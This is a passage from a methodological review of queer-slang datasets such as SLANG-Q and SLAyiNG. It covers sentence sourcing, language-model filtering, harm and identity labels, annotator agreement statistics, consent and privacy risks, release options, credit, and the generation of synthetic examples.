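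Denitto and Savoldi worked with a much larger file from the same project. They do not say which of these filters, if any, the earlier team applied to it. If the file contains only recent entries, older slang will be rare in it, which could explain why some of SLANG-Q's terms had no usable example. Nguyen, McGillivray and Yasseri (2018), in *Emo, love and god*, counted 2,661,625 Urban Dictionary entries in July 2016, more than 14 times as many as the file contains, so a term missing from SLANG-Q may have plenty of examples elsewhere on the site.

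The quality of Urban Dictionary's entries also varies. Nguyen and colleagues found opinions, jokes, nicknames and invented words such as "Emptybottleaphobia". Paid online workers did not recognise most of the meanings in a sample of entries. Readers can vote entries up or down, but entries with many upvotes also tended to have many downvotes. The number of votes therefore seems to depend more on how many people saw an entry than on how good it was.

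Sentences written to illustrate a word can be very different from ordinary conversation. SLANG-Q's example for "closeted" is a short comic dialogue in which a man calls himself a "deeply closeted gay man" and then denies being gay. The meaning is often easier to guess from such an example than from a real exchange, so a system could do well on SLANG-Q and still do poorly on an ordinary comment thread.

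Urban Dictionary's examples usually make sense on their own, so they are reasonable for testing whether a system can define a term. SLAyiNG's sources are better for testing whether a system can follow the slang as people use it with each other.

### Deciding which sense is in use

For SLANG-Q, the first author read all 3,184 matching sentences and decided whether each used the term in its queer sense. The two researchers discussed the ambiguous cases. This method is simple, and its results don't depend on how well a program handles slang.

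Having people read every sentence would have been impractical for SLAyiNG. At an assumed 20 seconds per sentence, one person would need about 18 hours to read 3,184 sentences but 1,100 hours to read 197,958. Veloso and colleagues therefore had a language model discard most of the false matches before people checked the rest.

To choose a model, the team first rated 6,591 of the raw sentences by hand for how well the slang definition fitted each one, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). They then had several models rate 250 of these sentences and compared their ratings with the human ones. They chose GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, which had an F1 score of 0.78.

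A filter's F1 score combines its precision (the share of kept sentences that are correct) with its recall (the share of correct sentences that it keeps), so it does not show which of the two is the problem. For a yes-or-no filter, an F1 of 0.78 could mean 78% for both, or perfect precision and only 64% recall. The second filter would lose more than a third of the correct sentences, so a builder should report both numbers.

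The wording of the prompt made little difference. The team tested five prompts on another 250 sentences, and F1 ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. The best prompt included a warning that many queer slang terms also have common, unrelated meanings. Even with that prompt, the model did not meet the team's standard for about 15% of the terms.

The team kept the sentences that GPT-5 Mini rated 5. If a term had none, they kept those rated 4 or 3. They then removed near-duplicates, except for terms with ten or fewer sentences, and checked 5,973 sentences by hand. Only 3,526 of these went into the public or restricted dataset. The other 41% or so used the term in the wrong sense, were harmful or were too doubtful to use. Anyone planning a similar project should expect to label far more sentences than they publish.

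People reviewing a filter's output can catch the bad sentences it lets through, but not the good ones it has already removed. A 2025 version of the SLAyiNG paper gives examples of both kinds of error by an earlier OpenAI model, o3-mini. The model accepted "hahaha you're a clever cunt!" as the queer sense of the word ("amazing"), a mistake that a person can easily correct. It also gave the lowest rating to sentences about "anticistamines", a joking name for feminising hormones that combines "antihistamines" and "anti-cis", and a filter that did this would remove the term from the dataset.

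Such errors make the finished dataset too easy. If the filtering model fails to recognise a word, it removes the sentences containing it, so tests on the remaining sentences won't reveal whether other models fail on that word too. GPT-5 Mini may well recognise "anticistamines", but it probably fails on other terms. Accepting ratings of 3 and 4 helps only when the model is uncertain, not when it is confidently wrong.

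A builder can estimate how many genuine uses a filter removes by having someone read a random sample of the rejected sentences. If a filter rejects 100,000 sentences and a reader finds 10 genuine uses of the slang in a sample of 500, the filter has probably removed about 2,000 genuine uses. Sampling each term separately is better, since the losses may all come from a few words. SLAyiNG's 6,591 hand-labelled sentences could also be used to estimate the loss, because the team labelled them before any filtering.

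The final sense labels also don't distinguish between a term's slang senses. SLAyiNG's labellers answer "yes" if any of the term's definitions fits, so a "yes" for "angel" means only that the word is slang in that sentence. A builder who wants to test for the specific sense needs to ask labellers which definition applies.

### Deciding whether a sentence is harmful

SLAyiNG's labellers used seven criteria for harm. For example, a sentence is harmful if it uses a slur to degrade people, promotes violent crime, or defends homophobia or another form of oppression. A slur alone does not make a sentence harmful, because the guidelines treat it as harmless when people reclaim it, discuss it, or recall being called it. One of the guidelines' examples, "I love hanging out at my local dyke bar!", is therefore harmless.

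Some of the criteria are hard to apply. One covers criticism of a minority "without a well founded argument", so the labeller has to judge the argument as well as the language. Two careful people could easily disagree about a sentence that criticises corporate Pride events or a particular drag show.

Denitto and Savoldi were stricter. They removed a sentence if either of them considered it harmful or vulgar. They kept reclaimed slurs only when the sentence's structure and tone clearly showed a friendly or neutral use, because Urban Dictionary has no reliable information about who wrote an entry. This removed 327 sentences, about a quarter of those that had passed the check for sense.

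Their approach makes the dataset safer to publish, and caution was reasonable with only two people judging. But much queer slang is about sex, and much of it is deliberately rude, so a dataset without vulgar sentences represents a politer version of the slang than many people use. SLANG-Q also contains few reclaimed words. It has only six terms in that category, which appear in 71 of its 1,024 examples. SLAyiNG's rules allow vulgar sentences that are not harmful, although the team had already excluded adult subreddits.

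Both public datasets contain only sentences that their makers judged harmless. A developer can use them to measure how often a filter wrongly flags friendly slang, but not whether it catches abuse. To test for both problems, Veloso and colleagues also made a set of 790 sentences, half of them harmful, covering 316 terms. They could do this because they had labelled the harmful sentences before removing them from the main dataset. Other dataset builders should also keep their rejected sentences, store them securely and record the reason for each rejection.

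### Deciding whether the author belongs to the group

Harm often depends on who is speaking, so SLAyiNG's labellers also judged whether the writer of each sentence belonged to the group that a term refers to. They could answer "yes", "no", "implied" or "unclear", or say that the sentence contained no identity term or slur. The guidelines label "I identify as a femme" as "yes" and someone who had fun at a bear bar as "implied". The second inference seems plausible but could be wrong, since the person might be a woman who went there with friends.

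SLANG-Q has no such label. Given how little Urban Dictionary reveals about its contributors, this is probably better than guessing.

To avoid guessing an author's identity, researchers can ask annotators to judge harm twice, first assuming that the author is in the ingroup and then that the author is in the outgroup. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They took 109 tweets by people who listed nonbinary pronouns in their profiles, blanked out the slur in each tweet, and inserted eight different slurs in turn. Trans and nonbinary annotators considered 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful when they assumed an ingroup author and 82.4% when they assumed an outgroup author.

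The words were the same each time, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed author. This is strong evidence that a single harm label leaves out something important. However, the percentages do not describe slurs in general, because the researchers chose tweets that appeared to use slurs harmlessly but that a toxicity classifier had rated as highly toxic. The study also had only six annotators, with two judging each text.

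Asking twice takes more time, but it does not require anyone to identify a real person as queer. Developers can also use the answers when a platform knows nothing about an author, because they show which sentences would be acceptable from anyone and which only from some people.

Another option is to provide more information about a post's author. The guidelines for MultiPRIDE, the competition described by Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, let entrants use the author's profile biography for Italian and Spanish posts, when available. A biography that includes the word "lesbian" is much better evidence than a single sentence, but it is also sensitive information. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* used authors' profiles in their entry and warn that nobody should use their system to identify or expose LGBTQ+ people.

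### Measuring agreement

When several people label the same sentences, a builder can measure how often they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical labels, but it can be misleading when almost every sentence gets the same label. Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 sentences with the following results.

| | B: harmless | B: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **A: harmless** | 90 | 4 |
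| **A: harmful** | 4 | 2 |

The annotators agree on 92 sentences, so their raw agreement is 0.92. But each of them calls 94% of the sentences harmless, so they would agree most of the time even if they assigned labels at random in those proportions. Agreement statistics try to correct for this. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use the formula

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

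They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Kappa uses the probability that two people with these habits would choose the same label by chance. Here, that is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

AC1 uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement when one label is very common. With two labels, the estimate is twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.113. With observed agreement of 0.92, AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

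For the same 100 sentences, kappa is 0.29, which looks poor, and AC1 is 0.91, which looks excellent. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when the labels are very unbalanced, and that AC1 tends to be more stable. But the low kappa also reflects a real problem in this example. Ten sentences were called harmful by at least one annotator, but only two of those by both. If the dataset is meant for finding harmful sentences, reporting AC1 alone would hide how badly the annotators agree about them. A builder should publish the full table of counts along with both statistics.

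Researchers often use fixed thresholds to describe agreement scores as "moderate" or "substantial". James points out that these thresholds are not universally accepted, and that scores from different statistics are not always comparable. James also recommends reporting a confidence interval, which matters most for small samples. In the 2025 version of SLAyiNG, for instance, three people labelled 25 sentences for sense. Their score on another statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.88, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 0.96.

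### Checking the labels with the community

One member of the SLAyiNG team, the principal annotator, labelled about 96% of the sentences alone, in batches of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,748. Between batches, the principal annotator and the other internal annotators labelled smaller sets and compared their answers. A single annotator is likely to be more consistent than a large group, but may also repeat the same mistake throughout the data. For example, someone who misunderstands a ballroom term will probably mislabel every sentence that contains it.

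Veloso and colleagues therefore recruited volunteers from outside the team. They excluded one who had little English and did not know the slang, which left 33. Each volunteer spent about 20 minutes labelling one of 22 sets of sentences. The AC1 scores for agreement between the team and the volunteers were 0.79 for sense, 0.66 for harm and 0.22 for the author's identity.

The paper also reports a kappa of 0 for both sense and harm, and attributes this to unbalanced labels. But kappa had to be 0, because the public dataset contains only sentences that the team had labelled as the right sense and harmless, so the team's answer was always the same. When one annotator always gives the same answer, observed agreement equals chance agreement, however often the other annotator agrees.

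For sentences like these, an AC1 of 0.79 corresponds to agreement on roughly four sentences in five, and 0.66 to roughly seven in ten. The sense labels are fairly reliable, but a developer should expect some errors. The harm labels look weaker, but the volunteers called very few of the public sentences harmful, so most of the disagreement must come from "I don't know" answers. The volunteers also labelled most of the restricted sentences, which the team had been unsure about, as harmless, so the team was, if anything, more cautious than the volunteers.

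The score of 0.22 for the author's identity is too low to rely on. The labellers had only one sentence to judge from, and the difference between "yes" and "implied" is small. Combining those two answers might improve agreement, but the labellers would still be missing any information that the sentence lacks. The labels are therefore a poor basis for comparing how a system treats ingroup and outgroup speakers.

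Checking only published sentences can reveal bad examples that the team let in, but not whether the principal annotator rejected good ones. To test for that, a builder should mix some rejected sentences, unmarked, into the sets that volunteers receive. This would also make the labels less uniform, so kappa would be informative again.

The volunteers were between 18 and 42 years old, and about a quarter were trans. Only 12% were native speakers of English, though another 70% described themselves as fluent. Most were confident they understood queer slang, and 85% used it at least occasionally, but only 24% said they would be likely to use the ballroom expression "to serve face".

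The questionnaire asked about age, gender, sexuality and English, but not about race, ethnicity or country. This is a serious gap because much of this slang comes from Black and Latine communities in the United States, and readers can't tell from the results whether anyone from those communities checked the labels. Dorn and colleagues asked their annotators about race and ethnicity in an optional survey, which four of the six answered.

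The 33 volunteers covered 22 sets, an average of one and a half per set, so for many sentences the community check was one person's opinion. SLANG-Q had even less checking, since Denitto and Savoldi report no agreement score and no labels from outside the team. The first author knows fan slang and queer internet language well, which suits much of the material in Urban Dictionary, but readers have no figures for judging the labels.

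A new dataset would be better with fewer sentences, each labelled by at least three people from the relevant communities, than with many sentences labelled by one person. The builder should also publish each person's labels separately, because people may disagree for good reasons. James cites research showing that models can learn better when these disagreements are preserved than when they are merged into a single answer. If two lesbians find a use of "dyke" friendly and a third finds it offensive, a majority vote records only that the sentence is harmless. With separate labels, a developer could treat it as a borderline case.

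## Consent, privacy, credit and release

The Reddit users whose comments appear in SLAyiNG wrote for other forum users, and few are likely to know that researchers have collected and labelled their comments. Researchers often collect public text this way, but queer slang adds a risk because it can suggest that the writer is queer. Before collecting anything, a builder has to decide whose words to take and whether to ask the writers. The builder also has to decide, before publishing, who may have the data, on what terms, and who gets credit.

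### Tracing a sentence to its author

Removing a username does not make a quotation anonymous, because anyone can search for the sentence online. *Reddit Research Ethics* (Reagle, 2023) describes a test on 22 research reports that drew on Reddit posts. Three reports quoted posts word for word, and 19 reworded them to hide the source. Using Reddit's own search, Google and RedditSearch, Reagle found the sources for all three verbatim reports and for 11 of the 19 reworded ones. Three is a small sample, but search engines match exact wording best.

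A search like this leads to an account, which may hold years of posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can use such posts to identify the person behind a pseudonym. Their system extracts identifying details from one person's text, searches for similar profiles elsewhere, and has a model compare the best candidates. A version with full internet access re-identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours. A ten-word sentence from SLAyiNG would give such a system very little information, but if a search for the sentence finds the account, the account's other posts may identify the person.

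*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) lists consequences of outing that range from lost jobs and schooling to torture, rape and killing, and mentions organised outing campaigns that led to suicides. In *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues warn that exposure through a dataset could be disastrous under an oppressive government, and cite a news report on Egyptian police, the dating app Grindr and arrests. A sentence from Reddit rarely shows which country its writer lives in, so dataset builders can't filter out the people at greatest risk and should assume that some of them are in the data.

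When Veloso and colleagues selected text for SLAyiNG, they skipped private and adult forums and dropped sentences with usernames, which also helped protect privacy. They anonymised the remaining entries and kept podcast excerpts too short for anyone to rebuild an episode from them. These steps keep out closed communities and obvious identifiers, but someone could still search for the source of a sentence because the original wording is unchanged.

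If someone can trace a sentence to the person who wrote it, SLAyiNG's label for the writer's identity becomes a published guess about that person's sexuality or gender. The label is also unreliable, so a builder would lose little by leaving it out of a public release.

Annotators need protection too. When Queer in AI, a volunteer-run international organisation of queer AI researchers, surveys its members, it withholds the exact count for any answer that fewer than four people gave (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, *Queer In AI*, 2023). By contrast, Veloso and colleagues report that one of their 33 volunteers identified as trans masculine, and someone who knows a few of the volunteers might recognise that person.

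Rewording the sentences would make them harder to trace, but it would also damage the evidence of how people use the slang. A builder who rewords them can test the result with Reagle's script in *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources*. Film dialogue and artificial sentences avoid the problem because no private person wrote them about their own life, but neither shows how people talk among themselves.

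### Asking people first

People who collect posts without asking usually argue that the posters chose to write in public and that contacting thousands of them is impractical. The second argument is weaker for a small, hand-checked dataset. Most of SLAyiNG's 3,405 public sentences come from Reddit, so the team would have had to contact the people who wrote roughly two thousand sentences, which is tedious but possible. Many would not reply, and dropping their sentences would make the collection smaller and less representative.

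A builder could also recruit people to contribute slang, using the same approach as the survey behind *WinoQueer* (2023). Researchers recruited consenting participants for that survey through university mailing lists, queer groups' chat channels and social media. They warned people about upsetting content and let them skip questions or stop at any time. People who make up examples on request may write like Urban Dictionary contributors, so it would be better to ask for messages they have already sent. Anyone else quoted in those messages would also need to agree.

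The consent form limits what a builder can do with the answers. Morch and Braun told their German participants that they would use the answers only for academic purposes. After such a promise, a builder could not release the answers under a licence that allows commercial use. Morch and Braun also promised to store nothing that connected an answer to a name or an IP address. This protects participants well, but it makes it hard to delete a person's answers on request, since nobody can tell whose they are. A builder could solve this by giving each contributor a random code to quote in a deletion request.

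The Urban Dictionary sentences in SLANG-Q are several steps removed from the people who wrote them, because Denitto and Savoldi took them from another team's release. The licence on that release covers how later teams may use the file, but it isn't evidence that the original contributors agreed to that use. The risk to contributors is probably lower than on Reddit, because they often invent the speakers in their examples.

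In the European Union, builders may also have to carry out a formal impact assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation requires one when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as Ashwin and colleagues note. A collection of sentences traceable to individuals and labelled by sexuality could well pose such a risk.

### The case for leaving slang uncollected

Some people would object to collecting this language even with consent, because for much of its history queer slang protected its speakers from outsiders who could not understand it. Naval investigators once misunderstood the phrase "friend of Dorothy" and went looking for a woman called Dorothy. With a good glossary, they would have been far more dangerous to the gay sailors they were trying to identify.

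Weber and colleagues describe critical refusal, in which people opt out of being measured or labelled at all. Its proponents object that inclusion requires people to fit stable categories that institutions can read. Some queer theorists go further and consider data science incompatible with queerness. Ashwin and colleagues do not reject all data collection, but they warn that "representation without privacy is a surveillance trap".

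A dataset can also harm people who are not in it. An oppressive government could use it to build a tool that supposedly detects queer people, as Ashwin and colleagues point out, even if nobody could identify a single author. Weber and colleagues warn that software that recognises ingroup language could expose people who speak in code. Such a tool could be dangerous even if it were inaccurate, since the police could act on its mistakes.

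Individual consent does not solve this problem, because a contributor in a safe country can agree to share a word that someone elsewhere still relies on for protection, and nobody can make the word secret again. The benefits may also go to others, such as companies that want better chatbots. Queer people also have reason to be wary of researchers. *Cruising Queer HCI on the DL* (2024), a review of research on queer people and computing, cites a finding that LGBTQ+ people are among the most heavily studied groups in privacy research on marginalised people. It adds that some researchers used LGBTQ+ people's privacy concerns as a case study without seeming invested in their experiences.

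The published literature probably understates support for refusal. Weber and colleagues observe that work on refusal is hard to publish in language technology because refusal does not lend itself to the labelling and evaluation the field expects.

The main reply is that software already processes this language, often badly. Ovalle and colleagues report that when AI conferences moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, some of their chat software blocked words such as "queer" and "lesbian". Companies also already have much of the text. Denitto and Savoldi's memorisation test suggested that at least one commercial model had been trained on many of their sentences. If careful researchers refuse to collect slang, those systems will keep processing it, and queer users will have less evidence to challenge the systems' mistakes.

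This reply is convincing for words such as "slay" and "shade", which appear on television and in public glossaries, but much weaker for a word that circulates only in closed groups. Such a word will be rare in most systems' training data, and labelled examples could teach a system to recognise it. A builder should therefore leave such words out unless the people who use them ask to have them included.

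Many words fall between these extremes. Veloso and colleagues acknowledge that many of SLAyiNG's terms are rarely used outside particular queer subcommunities, although public glossaries list them. For these terms, a builder should ask current speakers and be prepared to accept a refusal.

### Open, restricted and community-held data

A builder who does collect slang can release it in several ways.

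| Form of release | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone can check the labels and repeat a test | Nobody can recall the copies, and developers may train models on them |
| Copies on request | The holder can turn people away and knows who has the data | Someone must judge requests for years |
| Hosted test | Outsiders get scores but never see the sentences | Outsiders cannot check the labels, and someone must run the tests |
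| Community-held data | Members of the community set the terms and can change them | No group represents everyone, and volunteers may do most of the work |

SLAyiNG combines the first two. Veloso and colleagues restricted 121 sentences that they thought an ingroup member had written but could not classify as harmful or harmless. They consider these sentences easier to misuse. Other researchers lose little from the restriction, since the sentences make up only about 3% of the dataset.

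Still, the team may have restricted the wrong sentences, since the volunteers judged most of the 86 they reviewed harmless. Sentences that make careful readers hesitate are also among the most useful for testing a filter. And the team restricted sentences by how offensive they might be, which has little to do with the danger to their authors. "I identify as a femme" is a polite sentence, but if someone traced it to its writer, it could harm them more than a rude joke would. A builder who wanted to protect authors would restrict the traceable Reddit sentences and publish the film dialogue freely.

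Releasing a word list may also help harassers and censors. SLAyiNG's list adds little risk because its terms came from public glossaries, and censors can do a lot of damage with just a few ordinary words, as the conference chat software showed. The labelled sentences are a greater concern because someone could use them to train a detector. Veloso and colleagues say they do not condone using the data against queer people, but their statement will not prevent deliberate misuse.

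A licence has similar limits, and SLAyiNG's terms are unclear. Veloso and colleagues release their labels under CC BY 4.0 "where legally permissible". That licence allows commercial use, but they also say the dataset is for non-commercial academic research only. The licence does not cover the Reddit and podcast excerpts, whose rights the team does not hold, and the glossaries' definitions have their own conditions. Wiktionary and the Chew glossary, for instance, require people to share adaptations on the same terms. A builder should record the source and licence of every sentence and definition, so that users can remove anything they are not allowed to use.

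Queer in AI keeps the responses to its survey on a separate drive that only certain organisers can open, and outsiders see only combined statistics. A community group could hold a slang dataset in the same way, run tests for developers and give them only the scores. But to test a commercial model on its maker's servers, the group would have to send the test sentences to the company.

Ovalle and colleagues list other community-led groups in AI, including Masakhane, which works on African languages, and Te Hiku Media, which has developed tools for the Māori language. They credit such groups with a range of work, including building datasets and models. These groups show that communities can do the technical work themselves, although it may be clearer who belongs to a language community than who belongs to a queer one.

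A builder with one organisation's approval shouldn't claim to have the community's consent, because it is hard to settle who speaks for the community. Queer in AI had a president and officers for its first two years, then gave them up partly because no small group could represent such a varied community. When a 2022 conference in Abu Dhabi sought its approval for safety measures, Queer in AI refused, partly because approving them would have meant speaking for all queer people.

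### Credit and appropriation

Speakers who adopt terms from Black communities often drop the terms' history. Archie Crowley studied how this happens in a 2025 article whose title includes "And it just becomes queer slang". Crowley used the South Carolina interviews in which people called Black trans innovations "slang" and white ones "new terminology".

In an earlier dissertation, Crowley (2023) found that people associated Black trans innovations with youth and "coolness", and white trans innovations with setting standards. Black speakers thus got recognition for style but not authority over which terms everyone should use. Elon University's summary of the 2025 article similarly describes whiteness as a "structuring power" in debates about trans language. Interviews in one state can show how this reasoning works, but not how common it is.

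The words may lose their history again when they spread beyond queer communities. An essay in Out describes a student who jokingly asked men online if they were "studs", without knowing that the word comes from Black lesbian communities, where it means a kind of masculine Black woman. It also criticizes people for listing "tea", "gag" and "sis" as "Gen Z slang". Robinson traces Black queer language to the nineteenth-century drag balls of William Dorsey Swann.

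A dataset can repeat this process. SLANG-Q's categories show that queer people share "slay" with other groups, but not where the word came from. SLAyiNG does better because it keeps labels from its source glossaries that connect some terms to Black, African American or Latine communities. Those labels let Veloso and colleagues test whether models handle those communities' slang worse.

A term with no ethnic label may still have a Black origin that no glossary recorded, so a builder should distinguish "unknown" from "no particular group". If people disagree about where a word came from, the entry should give dated evidence for each account. An origin label can correct the record, but it does not give the originating community any money or control, and it has no effect on a model trained only on the sentences.

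However, a builder can make a term's origin part of the test. Denitto and Savoldi found that some model-written definitions captured a term's main meaning but omitted its connection to Black or Latine queer communities. If the reference definition includes that connection, graders can mark down answers that leave it out.

Contributors may want credit, but publishing their names could out them. Queer in AI lets people publish anonymously at its workshops. A builder could similarly let each contributor choose a real name, a pseudonym or no credit.

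### Pay, withdrawal and upkeep

The volunteers who checked SLAyiNG's labels worked for around 11 hours in total. At an assumed rate of $25 an hour, paying them would have cost about $275. Ashwin and colleagues recommend that researchers compensate participants, tell them how a system might use their data before asking for consent, and give communities the power to change or stop a project. For communities to have that power, researchers need to involve them before the term list is final, while they can still object to a word.

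Paying people can be harder than finding the money. Ovalle and colleagues report that PayPal works poorly in China, India and many African countries, that bank transfers are slow, and that payments often trigger false fraud alerts. Payment can also require people to reveal who they are. In a Queer in AI survey of people who had received its grants for graduate-school applications, 10% mentioned fear of outing themselves as a problem with universities' own fee waivers. A builder should therefore let people take part without pay if they don't want a payment record.

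Running a community organisation costs much more than a few hours of labelling. Queer in AI spent $100,658 in 2022, including $33,220 for two contractors, and still depended on volunteers, some of whom described exhaustion and anxiety. About 80% of its income that year came from corporate sponsors. It gave up $20,000 a year when it dropped Google as a sponsor in 2021. A community-run slang dataset could also come to depend on the companies whose systems it tests.

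Contributors should also be able to change their minds, but a builder can't promise complete deletion. SLAyiNG is on GitHub, which keeps earlier versions of files, so a deleted sentence remains in the project's history unless someone removes it there too. The builder also can't remove it from other people's copies or from models trained on them. Contributors need to know this before they agree. For text taken from public sites, a builder can provide an address for removal requests and regularly drop sentences whose authors have deleted the original posts.

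Even if nobody withdraws, the labels will go out of date. Weber and colleagues give the example of "transvestite", which was once inoffensive or clinical but acquired negative associations, and argue that good representation requires "constant rewriting by the affected community". Veloso and colleagues say that SLAyiNG is open to revision, but that doesn't ensure anyone will revise it. Denitto labelled SLANG-Q during an internship that ended in April 2026.

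A builder should name a maintainer, set dates for review, and arrange for a library or community archive to take over when funding ends. Reviewers should add new, dated labels and keep the old ones. If "transvestite" had been labelled this way every few years, researchers could see roughly when its meaning changed, and developers could avoid judging an old text by current usage.

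## Generating artificial examples

Builders who cannot get permission to use real sentences, or cannot find enough of them, can have a program write artificial ones or generate them from templates. These sentences, also called synthetic data, do not quote forum users, and a builder can produce thousands in an afternoon. But the slang in them reflects the template or model that produced it, and may differ from how people use it.

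Builders can insert slang into templates, have a language model rewrite standard sentences in slang, or have a model write as a queer character. Most evidence on how these methods go wrong comes from other kinds of text, such as short stories, general slang and staged bullying.

### Filling slang into templates

A template is a sentence with gaps. The builder writes the sentence, lists the words that can fill each gap, and has a program produce every combination. For example, "tea" means gossip in the template "[Name] spilled the tea about [person]", but almost certainly means the drink in "[Name] spilled the tea beside [person]". With 20 names and 10 people, the two templates give 400 sentences, and the builder knows what "tea" means in each without labelling them one by one.

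Templates give the builder close control, because the two sentences in a pair differ by one word. The main difficulty is writing templates that suit the slang. "Enby" is a noun and "throw shade" is a verb phrase, so they need different templates, and someone who knows the slang has to check that each term sounds natural in its sentence.

The drawback is that the 400 sentences contain only two constructions. A system that has learned that "tea about" means gossip would get them all right but might still fail on "Mother has tea". Developers should therefore judge how much evidence such a test provides by the number of templates, not sentences. Templates made from real sentences are more varied, and Dorn and colleagues made theirs from real tweets for their dataset, QueerReclaimLex.

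The words used to fill templates also need a reliable source. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) describes how WinoQueer combined templates with names, identity terms and phrases that people had picked out of survey answers by hand. It then tests whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could pick out the phrases instead. Only 38% of the model's phrases were correct without changes. Another 22% needed grammatical repair, 6% meant the opposite of what the respondent had written, and 31% expressed a stereotype that was not in the answer. Some lesbians had reported being catcalled, but the model's phrases led to the test sentence "Lesbians catcall others".

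Felkner and colleagues built a second version of WinoQueer from phrases GPT-3.5 produced, then scored language models on both versions. Scores on one explained only 14% of the variation in scores on the other, so the two versions measured largely different things. The study concerned prejudice, not slang, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5. But "Lesbians catcall others" is grammatical and resembles a real stereotype, so someone building a test would notice the error only by checking the survey answer.

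### Rewriting standard sentences in slang

The builder can make examples by giving a language model a standard English sentence, a slang term and the term's definition, then asking it to rewrite the sentence using the term without changing the meaning. Someone who uses the slang then checks the result. For example, "She insulted his shoes so subtly that he missed it" could become "She threw shade at his shoes and he missed it".

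This method keeps the meaning constant, so a developer can give both versions to a chatbot and compare the replies. Researchers can also use it to vary a chatbot's own language, as in Basoah and colleagues' experiments with a chatbot that used queer slang. Running the model costs little, but checking the pairs takes time, because a rewrite can change more than the vocabulary. A model might produce "Yas kween, she threw shade at his shoes, hunty!", which adds an enthusiasm that the original lacks. If a chatbot answered the two versions differently, the developer could not tell whether the slang or the enthusiasm caused the difference.

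The results are less realistic if the model also chooses the slang. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary with 58,197 generated by GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, each with a term, a definition and an example sentence. In one part of the study, the models received a meaning from the dictionary and supplied the term and the sentence, which is close to rewriting. In the other, they also chose the meaning.

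Both models invented words much more often than they gave existing words new senses, while the dictionary's slang was more evenly split between the two. Supplying the meaning reduced this imbalance in GPT-4o's output but did not remove it. A similar imbalance would be a serious fault in queer slang data, where terms such as "mother", "tea" and "bear" are hard for programs because they are existing words with new senses. But the comparison may exaggerate the problem. Wu and Sun asked for novel slang, which could have led the models to invent words, whereas a dictionary records slang that has already caught on.

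The subjects also differed. Sex and profanity were prominent in the dictionary's definitions, while typical words in GPT-4o's were "energy", "excitement" and "laughter". Wu and Sun suggest that alignment training steers models away from offensive subjects, but they did not test this. A model with this tendency would probably write a cheerful, polite version of queer slang.

A builder can avoid some of this by supplying the term as well as the meaning, but the sentences may still differ from real ones. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) took 377 Australian and Indian English slang terms, with Urban Dictionary examples that native speakers had checked, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new scenarios using each term. For Indian English, Gemini's texts averaged 468 characters, compared with 114 for the Urban Dictionary examples.

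Gemini's texts were also much easier to predict, with an average perplexity of 47, compared with 407 for the Urban Dictionary examples. A perplexity of 47 means that a model is about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely ones. Part of the difference comes from the prompt, which asked for named characters and specific settings. These details made the texts longer, and a longer text gives a model more context. Builders can reduce the effect by asking for short messages, but should still measure it.

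Both studies examined slang, but neither looked at queer slang in particular.

### Speaking as a queer persona

In the persona method, a builder tells a model to play a character with a given identity in a given setting, asks an everyday question, and collects many answers. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) used prompts of this kind, though not to look for slang. In one example, a friend asks about holiday plans. Google's Gemma 3, playing a cis man (a man who is not trans), described a small gathering at his parents' home. When it played a gay man, the character complained that an aunt had asked at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

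The builder controls the character's identity, the setting and the question, but not whether the model uses slang or which slang it uses. The text takes little effort to generate, but people still have to find and label the slang in it, as they would with real text. This method also gives the model the most freedom, so the model's assumptions about queer people affect everything the character talks about.

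The complaint about the aunt is believable, but queer characters in generated text return to such subjects too often. Ghosal and colleagues tested four models in five settings: housing, medical appointments, work, letters of recommendation and everyday conversation. They generated 18,600 texts for each model in each setting and removed the identity terms. They then trained a simple program to predict from the remaining words whether the prompt had specified a queer identity, a non-queer one such as "straight man", or neither. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting, the program identified the queer texts more reliably than the other two kinds. For instance, conversations with queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or medical transition, while other patients discussed a wider range of problems.

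People noticed the difference too. LGBTQ+ annotators read 204 everyday texts each from Gemma and Llama, again without the identity terms, and guessed whether each character was queer. Ghosal and colleagues estimated that the identity was clear in 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama's. These percentages are less certain than the difference in topics because they come from a statistical model that separates recognition from guessing, and because the researchers counted a neutral rating as a guess of "queer". The effect also depends on the setting, since letters of recommendation covered many of the same topics for every group.

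Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, found a similar pattern. They surveyed 97 people about how society views seven groups, asked GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 2 similar questions, and then had the models write stories and character descriptions. Respondents most often described both nonbinary and bisexual people as "confused". In the models' output, a nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and a village condemned a bisexual character as "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals".

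This is weaker evidence about everyday dialogue because the models are old, Ostrow and Lopez report only 50 texts per group, and asking for a story about "a bisexual character" encourages the model to make bisexuality the subject. Ghosal and colleagues used newer models and prompts that allowed any subject, and the models still kept writing about identity.

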